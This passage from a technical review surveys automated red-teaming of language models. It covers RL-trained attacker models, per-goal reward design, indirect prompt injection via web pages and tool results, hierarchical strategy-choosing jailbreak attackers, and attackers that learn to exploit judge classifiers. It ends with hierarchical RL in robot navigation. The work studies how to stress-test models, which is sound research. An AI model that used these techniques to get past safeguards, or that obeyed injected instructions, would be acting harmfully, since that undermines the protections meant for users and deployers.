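The method they set out to improve came from DeepMind, where Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher. Prompted with the start of a list of questions to ask someone, it wrote half a million questions, and a classifier marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked, then used reinforcement learning to raise the classifier's score. They minimised

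α × (KL penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement learning loss),

so a smaller α let the attacker move further from its starting point. With α = 0.3, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. With α = 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers.

The attacker's only goal was an offensive reply. For other failures, such as giving out real phone numbers, Perez and colleagues used separate prompts. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reports the same collapse. Its attackers, trained to cause toxic or untrue answers, converged on very similar prompts when the researchers removed a reward for variety within each batch.

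### From a goal to a reward

Each goal in Beutel and colleagues' system consists of an instruction stating what the attacker should bring about and a criterion stating what the judge should look for. In one harmless example, the instruction is to persuade the user to exercise daily, and the criterion is that the response "urges daily exercise".

Beutel and colleagues generated some of these pairs by giving a language model a short prompt with two example pairs and requesting 200 more that were as varied as possible. They ran prompts like this for several types of goal, including phrases to repeat, questions to answer and styles to respond in. They made other pairs from a dataset, published by Anthropic, of conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model. A language model wrote a goal and a criterion for each conversation. They told the model to make the criteria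 specific, for instance by naming a particular crime rather than crime in general, but not all of the examples in the prompt were this specific. One example's goal was to get a named politician's home address, but its criterion was only that the response gives an address, so anybody's address would count.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), which announced the research, illustrates the method with an example in which GPT-4 Turbo generates kinds of illicit advice. In the experiment on unsafe responses, however, the ideas came from the human testers who produced Anthropic's dataset, and a model only rewrote them as goals. GPT-4 Turbo did generate the goals for the prompt-injection experiment.

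Beutel and colleagues turned each criterion into a yes-or-no question about the target's response and asked a language model to answer it. The reward was the probability that the model answered yes. They adapted this from a technique for training models to follow a safety policy, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). That technique breaks the policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a refusal is judgemental, has a language model grade each one, and fits a reward to the grades. Beutel and colleagues needed one question per goal and no fitting, which made it practical to use thousands of different rewards.

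For unsafe responses, OpenAI added a second judge, which turned out to matter a great deal. The success reward was the average of the criterion's score and a score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier of harmful content.

### Four factors multiplied together

The full reward for an attack is

R = R_success × R_similarity × R_difference × R_length.

Multiplying makes it hard for the attacker to neglect one factor and make up for it on another.

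The similarity factor uses an example attack. For each goal, the attacker's prompt contains the instruction and a simple attack built from it. These examples rarely work, but they are as varied as the goals. The factor compares the embedding of the new attack with that of the example:

R_similarity = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(cos − 0.75))),

where cos is their cosine similarity. A cosine of 0.75 gives 0.5, a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.82, and an exact copy gives 0.92. Copying is still a bad plan, because the examples seldom succeed and a low success score lowers the whole product.

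The difference factor applies when the attacker makes several attempts at one goal. In the multi-step version, the attacker writes five attacks in a single conversation during training. After each one, it receives a message with the result, a warning if the attack was too similar to earlier ones, and a request for a new attack on the same goal. The raw score is one minus the cosine similarity to the closest earlier attempt. Beutel and colleagues compared this score with the others in the training batch, so an attack of average novelty gets 0.5. Each attempt is trained only on its own reward, so the attacker gets no credit for an attempt that helps a later one succeed.

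The length factor penalizes long attacks because adding arbitrary text can make an attack look original. It is 1 for attacks of up to 100 units and falls to 0.5 for those of 200 or more.

The similarity factor applies only to the first attack in a conversation, and the difference factor applies only to later ones. After the first attack, nothing in the reward encourages an attack to resemble the example for its goal.

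### Comparing style without the goal

Even with varied goals, Beutel and colleagues found that attacks often followed one pattern with only the subject changed. Tava later measured how repetitive attacks can become when the reward is for success alone and the target does not change. In the last four of 24 training iterations, the most common four-word opening began between 80% and 92% of the attacks, whatever the request. *Learning to Attack and Defend* used a stricter reward, which required the response to be on topic as well as harmful or detailed, but its attacker also settled on a few framings. The paper concluded that a remedy probably has to measure the diversity of attack strategies.

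Beutel and colleagues had already tried something close to this. They wanted the difference factor to ignore what an attack was about and compare only how it was made. They took the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch and used a QR decomposition, a standard procedure in linear algebra, to find a set of perpendicular directions that spans them. With those directions as the columns of a matrix Q, the projection onto the goals is

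P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ.

Because the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, QᵀQ is the identity matrix and P is simply QQᵀ. Subtracting the projection from an attack's embedding φ(p) leaves the part that the goals don't account for:

φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P.

The difference score for the attack at step T is then

1 − max cos(φ_style(p_t), φ_style(p_T)),

where the maximum is over the earlier attempts t.

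For example, suppose embeddings have three coordinates and the goals span the first two. One attack has the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8) and another has (0, 0.6, 0.8), so they share a style but differ in subject. Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.64. After the projection, both become (0, 0, 0.8), so their similarity is 1 and the second attack gets no novelty reward. Under the ordinary measure, the attacker could have earned a reward just by changing the subject.

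The separation of style from subject is rougher in practice. The projection removes the example attacks' phrasing along with their subjects. What counts as style also depends on which goals are in the batch. If the batch had as many goals with linearly independent embeddings as the embedding space has dimensions, the projection would remove everything.

### Unsafe responses

For the experiment on unsafe responses, Beutel and colleagues used 5,000 goals for training and 654 for testing. They trained three versions of each attacker, and each version made ten attempts at every test goal. An attack counted as successful if the Moderation API scored the target's response above 0.5 in any category. Diversity is based on the average cosine similarity between attacks, and higher scores mean the attacks are less alike. Style diversity is the same measure after the projection. The ± figures show the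 spread across the three trained versions.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Per-goal reward and similarity, single-step | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
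| Multi-step | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
| Multi-step, style only | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

The plain attacker, rewarded with the Moderation API score and a length penalty, shows the collapse clearly. In the published samples, it answered different goals with exactly the same attack, on both the first attempt and the tenth. The single-step attacker with per-goal rewards succeeded 7 percentage points less often but raised diversity from 0.02 to 0.11. Making it multi-step increased diversity slightly more. Every trained attacker was still much less diverse than the untrained one, whose attacks almost never worked.

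When only the best of ten attacks on each goal counts, the plain and multi-step attackers both succeed on 100% of the goals. The plain attacker managed this with nearly the same attack every time because the harm classifier did not check which goal the response had met.

The comparison with the curiosity reward is less reliable. A spread of 0.42 around a mean of 0.69 means that at least one of the three versions did far worse than the others. Two details of the test may also have put the curiosity attacker at a disadvantage. Beutel and colleagues ran all attackers at temperature 0, at which a model always picks its most likely next word, which removes the randomness that the curiosity attacker's entropy bonus encourages. They also compared its attacks with only the last ten batches, so an attacker could repeat an older attack and have it count as new. However, the score may overstate how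 well the curiosity attacker did. Beutel and colleagues found its attacks fairly uniform to the human eye, and the samples read more like strings of keywords than sentences.

Beutel and colleagues grouped the attacks by attempt number, with the first attempts at all the goals in one group and the second attempts in another. Their diversity score therefore mostly reflects how much attacks on different goals differ. Tava measured how much attacks on the same goal differ, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

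### Prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or the output of a software tool. The attack succeeds if the model follows the instruction. No general classifier can detect success, because a response that includes a certain link may be correct for one user and a successful attack on another. Using a separate success criterion for each goal solves this problem. Beutel and colleagues believed theirs was the first automated method for finding such attacks.

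GPT-4 Turbo wrote the goals, which included adding a link, an image or a given phrase to the response, answering an unrelated question, and responding in an unusual style. There were 4,664 goals for training and 1,102 for testing. The attacks went into web pages during training and into the results of function calls during testing, so the attacker was tested on new goals in a new setting. The criterion provided the only success reward and the only measure of success.

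| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Per-goal reward and similarity, single-step | 0.32 ± 0.10 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Multi-step | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
| Multi-step, style only | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

Training raised success from 2% to between 32% and 42% with almost no loss of overall diversity. Part of that diversity comes directly from the goals, since an attack that asks for a link usually has to name it. Style diversity, a measure that removes much of this effect, fell for all three trained attackers.

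The table gives little evidence that the multi-step method increases variety. On average, the ordinary multi-step attacker's attacks were no more diverse than the single-step attacker's by either measure, and the style-only version's lead in style diversity is within the spread between runs. Beutel and colleagues base their case on the finding that the multi-step attackers' attacks became more varied over the ten attempts, while the single-step attacker, which they had not trained to make repeated attempts, kept writing nearly the same attack.

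Plain reinforcement learning and the curiosity reward are missing from this table because both need a general judge. The experiment therefore shows that per-goal rewards allow training on a problem the older methods could not address. It doesn't show that an attacker trained with per-goal rewards finds more kinds of failure than another trained attacker would.

### How many attacks reached their own goal

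In the experiment on unsafe responses, success meant that the target had produced something harmful. Beutel and colleagues also checked the responses against the criteria, to see how often the target had done what the goal described:

| Attacker | Harmful response | Response met the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Per-goal reward and similarity, single-step | 0.89 | 0.15 |
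| Multi-step | 0.86 | 0.03 |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives an upper limit on goal adherence, the share of successful attacks that bring about the assigned goal. The limit is about 17% for the single-step attacker and 3.5% for the multi-step one. The multi-step attackers produced the most varied attacks of any trained model in this experiment, but almost none of that variety came from causing the failures on the list. If 0.03 is an average over all ten attempts, like the other figures, the multi-step attacker met its goal about 200 times in 6,540 attempts. Even if each success was for a different goal, it reached less than a third of the list.

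Beutel and colleagues' explanation is that the attacker had difficulty satisfying both judges and often ended up optimising only the Moderation API score. Averaging the two scores permits this. Suppose one attack reliably draws a harmful but irrelevant response, with a harm score of 0.95 and a criterion score of 0.05. Its reward is 0.5. Another attack pursues the assigned goal and averages 0.4 from each judge, so its reward is 0.4. The first attack earns the higher reward, and the attacker can use it for every goal.

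Beutel and colleagues mention multiplying the two scores as an option. The irrelevant attack would then earn almost no reward, as in Wang and colleagues' grid attacker. But early in training an attacker rarely scores well with either judge, so the product would nearly always be close to zero. Rewards this small hurt training, as Beutel and colleagues found with the other factors.

The gap between 0.15 and 0.03 probably has to do with how the multi-step version works. After the first attempt, the similarity factor no longer applies, and the difference factor rewards the attacker for moving away from what it has already written. The messages between attempts may have made this worse, because they report a success whenever the reward is above 0.1. When two scores are averaged, a harm score a little over 0.2 is enough, even if the response ignores the goal. The published samples fit this account.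 For two of the goals, the multi-step attackers' first attacks work some of the goal's wording into a request about a different crime, and their tenth attacks have nothing to do with the goal.

None of this happened with prompt injections, where the criterion was the only success reward, so every success met the goal by definition. The goals in that experiment were also mostly harmless, so the target's safety training was less likely to make it resist them. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the second judge.

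### Where the variety came from

Beutel and colleagues ran an ablation on unsafe responses, leaving out one part of the system at a time, which helps to locate the source of the added diversity. They ran each version once. The attacker with per-goal criteria but no similarity factor was about as repetitive as the plain attacker, while the one with the similarity factor but no criteria was much more varied.

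One probable reason is that the similarity reward is easier to get. It depends only on what the attacker writes, so the attacker can raise it on every attempt, whereas it meets a criterion only when the target complies with that particular goal. If diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between attacks, that average was about 0.76 for the untrained attacker. An attack no closer to its own example than to any other attack would therefore get a similarity factor of about 0.5, compared with 0.8 or more for a close match, which gives the attacker a steady incentive to write different text for different goals.

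The list of goals mattered in this experiment mainly as a supply of varied texts to imitate. This effect is weaker than the one that motivates the split, which depends on each attack causing its intended failure. The diversity score compares only the attacks, so it would not show whether they all led to the same failure.

Some of the successes may also have been errors by the judge. Beutel and colleagues trained and tested the attacker with the same classifier, the Moderation API, so an attacker that had learned to trigger false alarms would have scored well. They acknowledge the problem and report some anecdotal evidence that narrower criteria reduce it.

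### A later system with one criterion per goal

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA later tried a similar design on harmful goals, without using a general harm score. They started from written descriptions of goals such as producing malware or leaking data. For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging the response. The attacker, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, received a reward of 1 for an attack that passed the rubric, 0 for one that failed it, and −0.2 for badly formatted output. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) also scores its attacker by comparing the response with the assigned goal.

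Padmakumar and colleagues' best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal used in training, compared with 34% before training. A stronger model applied the rubrics in this test. The harder test used goals that the attacker had never seen, and replaced the rubrics with detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Many of these detectors are fixed rules that search for a pattern in the response, so the attacker could not have learned their weaknesses from its reward. The success rate rose from 21% to 29%, and to 38% for an attacker trained against a different target. This result is better evidence that an attacker can learn to pursue the goal it is given than the experiment on unsafe responses is. It also shows that much of the skill did not transfer to new goals. Success on some of the unseen goals peaked early and then fell as training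 continued.

On average, successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse than those from the best trained ones. Adding a diversity reward improved both success and diversity in some runs and made others collapse. But training on many goals seemed to keep the attacker from exploiting its judge. When Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on a single goal with a garak detector as the reward, it learned simpler attacks and exploited the detector more often.

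### A prompted goal proposer

In both systems, a prompted language model wrote the goals before the attacker's training began and received no reward or feedback afterwards. Goals that were impossible, too easy or nearly identical to others stayed on the list. These experiments are therefore evidence about training an attacker on given goals, not about training a model to choose them.

They are also weak evidence about the quality of the lists. Beutel and colleagues took their test goals from the same sources as their training goals, so both sets would lack any kind of failure that GPT-4 Turbo or Anthropic's testers had not thought of. The researchers also did not compare a generated list with one written by experts, or a long list with a short one.

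Padmakumar and colleagues found a more basic fault in their proposer, the model that wrote the attackers' prompts. For some of the unseen goals, it changed the details so much that the attackers were no longer pursuing what the detector looked for. Neither the trained attackers nor the untrained one ever succeeded on these goals, and more training could not have helped. They recommend checking goal descriptions carefully before using them with an existing detector.

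## Two-level attackers that learn which strategy to use

Even with a fixed list of goals, Tava's attackers settled on much the same method for most of them. In a two-level attacker, the high level picks a strategy for reaching a given goal, and the low level writes the message. The pressure towards repetition remains, and now affects the high level's choice of strategy. But the split lets researchers supply strategies that differ from one another, and lets the attacker learn which of them work against a particular target.

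### A conversation as a decision process

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Automatic LLM Red Teaming*, trained a two-level attacker for conversations of several turns. The state is the conversation so far, and each turn adds the attacker's message and the target's reply to it. A single policy that chooses one token at a time gets little feedback, since it may write a hundred tokens before it receives a reward. Belaire and colleagues therefore trained one policy to plan each turn and another to choose the tokens.

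At each turn, the high level reads the goal and the conversation and produces a guide, which is a short instruction for the next message. In one version, it picks from ten hand-written templates. Eight give the attacker a persona, such as a journalist, and two have it ask about the conversation so far. The program adds the goal and a few topic words to the chosen template. In another version, a fine-tuned language model writes the guide. The low level then reads the conversation and the guide and writes the message. In Sutton and colleagues' terms, a guide works like an option that can start at any turn and always stops after one message.

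PPO trains both levels, and each has its own value function. The high level's function estimates the value of guide g in state s for goal σ:

Q₁(s,g,σ) = E[R(v) − R(a) + γV₁(s′,σ)].

R is a harm score from Llama Guard, which scores each message in the context of the conversation. V₁ is the average of Q₁ over the guides that the high level might choose next. The first term rewards a harmful response, the second penalises an openly harmful message to make the attack harder to detect, and the third rewards preparation for later turns. With γ = 0.99, a guide that gets no immediate reward but leads to a conversation with a value of 0.8 has a value of about 0.79, compared with about 0.60 for a guide that gets an immediate reward of 0.4 and leads to a conversation with a value of 0.2.

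The goal is an input to this function, but the reward does not depend on it, because R measures harm of any kind. In one published conversation, the goal concerns self-harm and the target's last response is about bullying.

### Credit for single tokens

The low level's reward starts from a score for the whole message:

G = R(v) − R(a) + cos(φ(g), φ(a)).

The last term, the similarity between the embeddings of the guide and the message, rewards the low level for following the guide. To divide the score among tokens, the program masks a token, recalculates G, and credits the token with the original G minus the new one. Suppose the response has a harm score of 0.8, the message has a harm score of 0.3, and the similarity is 0.5, so G is 1.0. If masking one word changes these numbers to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5, G rises to 1.1 and the word's credit is −0.1. The credit is negative because the word added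 0.2 to the message's harm score but only 0.1 to the response's.

When two words carry the same signal, masking one token at a time makes both appear to contribute nothing, because the other word is still there. Belaire and colleagues therefore mask pairs as well. A message of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, so they use only the five tokens with the highest attention weights inside Llama Guard, which gives five single masks and ten pairs. A token's credit is the average effect of the five masks that include it. The low level's value function then adds the discounted credit of later tokens. In their tests, this method did better than masking only single tokens, dividing the reward equally, or giving more of it to later tokens.

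The program rescores the target's response to the full message instead of sending the masked message to the target. This saves a great deal of computation, but a word that persuaded the target to comply earns credit only if removing it changes Llama Guard's scores or the similarity to the guide. The low level therefore learns which words affect how the judge scores the exchange, and these may differ from the words that affected the target.

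### What each level contributed

Belaire and colleagues tested the parts of the attacker on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The target was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that received only the latest message, and the attacker had five attempts at each request. In some versions, they froze one level and only the other could learn.

| Version of the attacker | Success within five attempts |
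|---|---|
| Both levels trained | 75.2% |
| High level frozen | 47.0% |
| Low level frozen | 40.7% |
| Low level only | 31.2% |
| Untrained | 2.1% |

The full attacker beat the low level alone by 44 percentage points, but it has extra text in its prompt as well as a learned choice of strategy. That text also carries the goal, which only the high level receives directly, so an attacker without guides may not know what it is meant to achieve. Belaire and colleagues also varied the number of templates. Adding more improved the attacker only slightly, while removing all of them made its attacks 60–80% less successful. This suggests that having some guide matters more than having many to choose from.

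The version with a frozen high level is a better comparison because it still receives guides. Training the high level to choose them raised success from 47.0% to 75.2%, which is the paper's best evidence that learning which strategy to use helps. That training may also have improved the attacker's messages, which could explain some of the gain. During training, the attacker writes several candidate messages at each turn and usually sends the one that the high level's value function rates highest.

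The two levels' contributions overlap. Compared with the untrained attacker, training only the high level adds about 39 points and training only the low level adds about 45. Training both adds 73, less than the 84 points the separate gains add up to. The versions with only one level trained also did worse than two existing methods, X-Teaming at 50.5% and WildTeaming at 65.0%. WildTeaming learns no policy and randomly combines harmful requests with known tactics.

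When the target received the whole conversation, the full attacker's success within five attempts fell to 62.5% and WildTeaming's fell to 10.3%. The two-level attacker is better suited to this setting, but WildTeaming was not designed for it. Belaire and colleagues adapted the older methods by adding the conversation history to their prompts.

The judge is another source of doubt, because Llama Guard supplied the reward for both levels and a version with more training had more opportunity to learn to exploit Llama Guard's errors. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of three people. The people counted 45.8% of the responses as successful attacks, while a version of Llama Guard counted 73.3%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successful and failed attacks, was 0.729. These figures imply that it caught about 98% of the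 real successes but also flagged about 52% of the failures. The error rate may have been different for Belaire and colleagues' responses, but with this many false alarms, an attacker could earn reward for many failed attacks.

### Diversity without a diversity reward

The two versions with a high level scored 0.92 and 0.85 on embedding diversity, and the low level alone scored 0.55. Belaire and colleagues did not reward diversity, so this result supports the idea that choosing a strategy separately makes attacks more varied. They make the stronger claim that guides are necessary and sufficient for avoiding mode collapse.

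However, the low level's reward indirectly encouraged variety by favoring messages that resembled their guides, which differed in persona, topic words and goal. OpenAI's attackers became more varied for a similar reason when Beutel and colleagues rewarded them for attacks that resembled varied examples. Embedding diversity cannot distinguish an attacker with many strategies from one that mostly repeats the different subjects in its guides.

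Belaire and colleagues also recorded how often each guide followed each other guide, which is more direct evidence about strategy. The high level often began by asking the target to clarify something and then used a range of personas, without settling on one fixed sequence. But the template version can only choose from its ten templates. *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to explore for strategies.

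### The same strategies in a tree and in a list

TRAP allows a cleaner test of hierarchy because Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh gave two versions of their attacker the same 36 strategies and the same method for turning a strategy into messages. The versions differed only in how they chose a strategy. Both used a bandit, a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward only for the option it picked.

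In the tree version, related strategies share a branch. The program starts at the root and picks one branch at a time until it reaches a strategy, favouring branches that have led to high scores. After each attack, it uses the judge's score to adjust every choice along the path, so a success also makes related strategies more likely. In the flat version, the program picks directly from the list of 36 strategies and learns about each one separately. Both versions ignore the goal when choosing, so they learn which strategies work against a target in general and apply this to later goals.

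Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh used 52 harmful objectives from AdvBench, another public collection, and allowed ten attempts at each. Neither version succeeded against one of the seven targets, GPT-OSS-120B. The results for the other six were:

| Target | Tree | Flat list | Tree's lead in objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 92.3% | 84.6% | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.2% | 92.3% | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73.1% | 71.2% | 1 |
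| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.1% | 96.2% | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.4% | 38.5% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 80.8% | −2 |

Most of these leads are a single objective, or 1.9 percentage points. Over all six targets, the tree version succeeded on 247 of 312 objectives and the flat version on 241. If the two were equally good, the tree version would still lead on at least five of six targets about 11% of the time. Success rates also vary between runs. When Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh ran their main system three times on 30 objectives against GPT-4o mini, it succeeded on 43.3%, 43.3% and 53.3% of them. Their comparison of the tree and flat versions, which they present as support for hierarchy, is also consistent with no effect.

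A tree had little opportunity to help in this test. Sharing feedback between related strategies should help most when successes are rare and there are many strategies to try. But against Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-V3.2, both versions succeeded on nearly every objective, and the program stopped working on each objective after the first success. There were also only 36 strategies, few enough for the program to learn about each one separately.

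The number of strategies had a larger effect on one target, GPT-4o mini, where a tree with 164 strategies reached 61.5% and the tree with 36 reached 40.4%. On the other five targets, the difference was at most six points. Removing the store of earlier successful attacks, which the program used as examples, had an even larger effect. It reduced the 164-strategy tree's success rate against GPT-4o mini to 23.1% of objectives. These figures are noisy too, since the main system reached only 44.2% with the same 164 strategies and a store that also collected new successes.

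A longer list of strategies can make learning harder. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) trained a flat policy to choose among five ways of rewriting a prompt. When they added five more techniques that had worked in earlier research, the policy did worse on every target with the same amount of training. A tree might prevent this loss, but Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh did not compare the tree of 164 strategies with a flat list of all 164, which would be needed to test this.

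Mohammedalamen and colleagues also found that other design choices had opposite effects on different targets. A graded reward had a higher success rate than a pass/fail reward on a small Llama model (36.8% against 32.4%) but a lower one on a Qwen model (46.4% against 63.1%). Longer episodes helped against the Llama models and hurt against the Qwen model. The team measured success by similarity to a reference answer and the absence of refusal words, so these rates are rough. The reversals still suggest that Belaire and colleagues' results with a frozen level, which came from a single Llama target, may not hold for other targets. There is stronger evidence that having guides helps. Within 30 attempts, and with the whole conversation available to the target, attackers with template guides beat the low level alone by at least 31 points on each of four targets.

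TRAP's results also give a reason to learn strategies separately for each target. Strategies that hide or encode a request ranked first of eight families against DeepSeek-V3.2 and last against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh compared the tree and the flat list only by success rate, so their experiment does not show whether one finds a wider range of techniques than the other. None of these experiments establishes whether hierarchy helps by improving exploration or by making learning easier. Researchers have studied that question more directly in robot navigation.

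### Choosing the goal and the tactic together

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit to choose the goal as well as the tactic, so its high level is also a limited goal proposer. It starts from WildTeaming's collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics, which gives about 670 million combinations of one request and one tactic, and more than eight trillion of one request and two tactics. WildTeaming picks combinations at random, whereas the bandit is meant to learn from each result which other combinations are likely to work.

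Before each attack, the program draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic. It represents each request and tactic by ten numbers derived from its embedding. A small neural network uses these numbers to predict each combination's reward and how uncertain that prediction is. The program draws a random score from each predicted range and selects the combination with the highest score. A combination with an uncertain prediction can therefore be selected even if its expected reward is lower, which keeps the program exploring. An untrained attacker model writes the attack, Llama Guard judges the target's response, and the program updates the network. The program also blocks any combination that has already succeeded, so it can get further rewards only by applying what the network has learned to new combinations.

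One setting controls how widely the random scores vary. Zymet and colleagues tested an exploring version with wide variation and an exploiting version with narrow variation. The table shows the results of 10,000 attacks on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each using one tactic. The last three columns cover only successful attacks.

| Choice of request and tactic | Successes | Distinct requests | Distinct tactics | Mean similarity |
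|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
| Learned, exploring | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Learned, exploiting | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

The exploiting version had five times as many successes as random choice, but its successes covered only 22% more requests. The exploring version had about a third as many successes as the exploiting one but covered more requests than either alternative, without making the attacks noticeably more alike. It also covered the most requests on the other two targets.

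The exploiting version's successful requests also became more alike as it learned. Against Mistral-7B, their average similarity rose from 0.147 in the first 500 successes to 0.332 in the last group, while the exploring version's stayed at about 0.15 to 0.16. Blocking successful combinations prevented exact repetition, but the program could still move towards subjects on which the target was weak. Its tactics remained much more varied, with about 480 different ones in every 500 successes. Zymet and colleagues suggest that the targets' safety training protects against particular kinds of request more than particular kinds of tactic.

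Adding tactics to each attack reduced the repetition of requests. With three tactics instead of one, the exploiting version's successes against Mistral-7B covered 3,663 requests instead of 2,613, although total successes fell slightly. The number of requests is a rough guide to coverage, because many requests in such a large collection are similar. When Zymet and colleagues grouped the successful requests against Llama 3 by meaning, they found 14 groups for the exploring version and 24 for the exploiting one. The 24 groups were narrower and came from nearly three times as many successes. The two versions covered similar kinds of harm, but the exploiting version concentrated more on medical and health topics.

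Training against one target helped the program somewhat against another. After training on Mistral-7B, the exploring version succeeded in 18.4% of attacks on Llama 3 and the exploiting version in 25.4% without further training, compared with 8.8% for random choice.

Zymet and colleagues also tested their trained program with a fixed goal, as in Belaire and colleagues' attacker. They gave it each of 400 HarmBench requests and let it choose only the tactic, with up to 150 attempts per request. It succeeded on 93.4% of the requests against Llama 3, compared with a published 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest of the other methods they listed. But with that many attempts, an attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt would succeed on about 95% of requests. Zymet and colleagues did not repeat the test with random tactics, so it is unclear how much the learned choice of tactic contributed.

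## What hierarchy adds in robot navigation experiments

A two-level attacker could beat a flat one by exploring better or by learning more from the same experience. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested both explanations on simulated robots and attributed most of hierarchy's benefit to exploration. Testers can get much of that exploration from a flat agent using simpler methods.

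### A high level that sets targets

Most of their experiments use HIRO, an agent that Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Every c steps, HIRO's high level observes the state s and sets a goal g, which is a desired change in the robot's position. The low level controls the joints at every step. If the robot's next state is s′, the low level's reward is

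r = −‖s + g − s′‖,

the negative of the remaining distance to the target. The program then changes the goal to s + g − s′, which keeps the target in the same place. If the target is 5 units ahead and the robot moves 1 unit towards it, the reward is −4 and the new goal is 4 units ahead. The high level's reward is the sum of the task's own rewards over the c steps. The low level therefore gets useful feedback from the start, even if the robot is nowhere near completing the task.

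Both levels learn at once, which makes old experience misleading. A goal that once made the robot stumble to the left may now make it walk straight ahead. Before reusing a stored record, HIRO replaces its goal with whichever of ten candidates makes the recorded actions most likely under the current low level. The candidates are the original goal, the change in position that occurred, and eight random variations on that change.

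The robot is a simulated four-legged "ant". In AntMaze, it walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In AntPush, a movable block stands in the way. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block to where it closes off the path, so it must first go around the block and push it aside. In the 2018 tests, HIRO succeeded 99% of the time in the maze and 92% in the pushing task, while a flat agent made almost no progress. The 2019 experiments added AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, in which the ant pushes a small block to a target.

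### Four possible benefits

HIRO's high-level decisions last longer than a flat agent's, and they concern positions instead of the forces on each joint. Either difference could help with training or exploration:

| Difference | How it could help training | How it could help exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions last several steps | Episodes contain fewer decisions, so rewards reach early ones sooner | The robot keeps going in one direction for a while |
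| Decisions concern positions | The value of a position is easier to learn than the value of a joint force | A random position takes the robot somewhere, while random joint forces may not |

A random walk shows why persistence helps exploration. If a robot moves one unit left or right at random on each of 100 steps, the standard deviation of its final position is 10 units. If it chooses a direction at random every ten steps and keeps it until the next choice, the standard deviation is about 32 units. In general, for n steps with a new choice every c steps, the standard deviation is √(nc).

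In HIRO, c normally controls both how long a goal lasts while the robot collects experience and how many steps each high-level training example covers. Nachum and colleagues varied these separately, with five runs at each setting. In AntMaze and AntPush, training examples had to cover more than one step, but making them longer still brought no clear gain. Longer-lasting goals during exploration tended to help in every task except AntMaze. Even with single-step goals, HIRO often made progress where the flat agents made almost none, so goal duration alone could not explain its advantage.

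The next experiment tested whether hierarchy makes learning itself easier. Alongside HIRO, the researchers trained a flat "shadow" agent that drew 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. The shadow agent could learn from what HIRO had discovered, but it still had to learn which joint forces to apply. It did about as well as HIRO in three tasks and slightly worse in AntMaze, provided that it used multi-step returns, which update a value estimate using the rewards from several steps at once. Three steps worked best. A flat agent with multi-step returns but only its own experience still made almost no progress. Choosing positions instead of joint forces therefore did little to make learning easier, and the flat agent had lacked the experience that HIRO collected.

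### Exploration without a hierarchy

The shadow agent still depended on HIRO to explore, so Nachum and colleagues built two methods in which no policy directs another.

Explore & Exploit trains two flat agents, one to maximise the task reward and the other to reach randomly drawn positions. At fixed intervals, the program gives control of the robot to the first agent with probability 0.8 or the second with probability 0.2. Both agents learn from all the experience collected. Because the second agent's goals are drawn at random, no part of the system learns which goals are useful.

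Switching Ensemble trains five flat agents on the task reward and picks one at random at fixed intervals. It uses no goals, and the variety comes from differences between the five policies.

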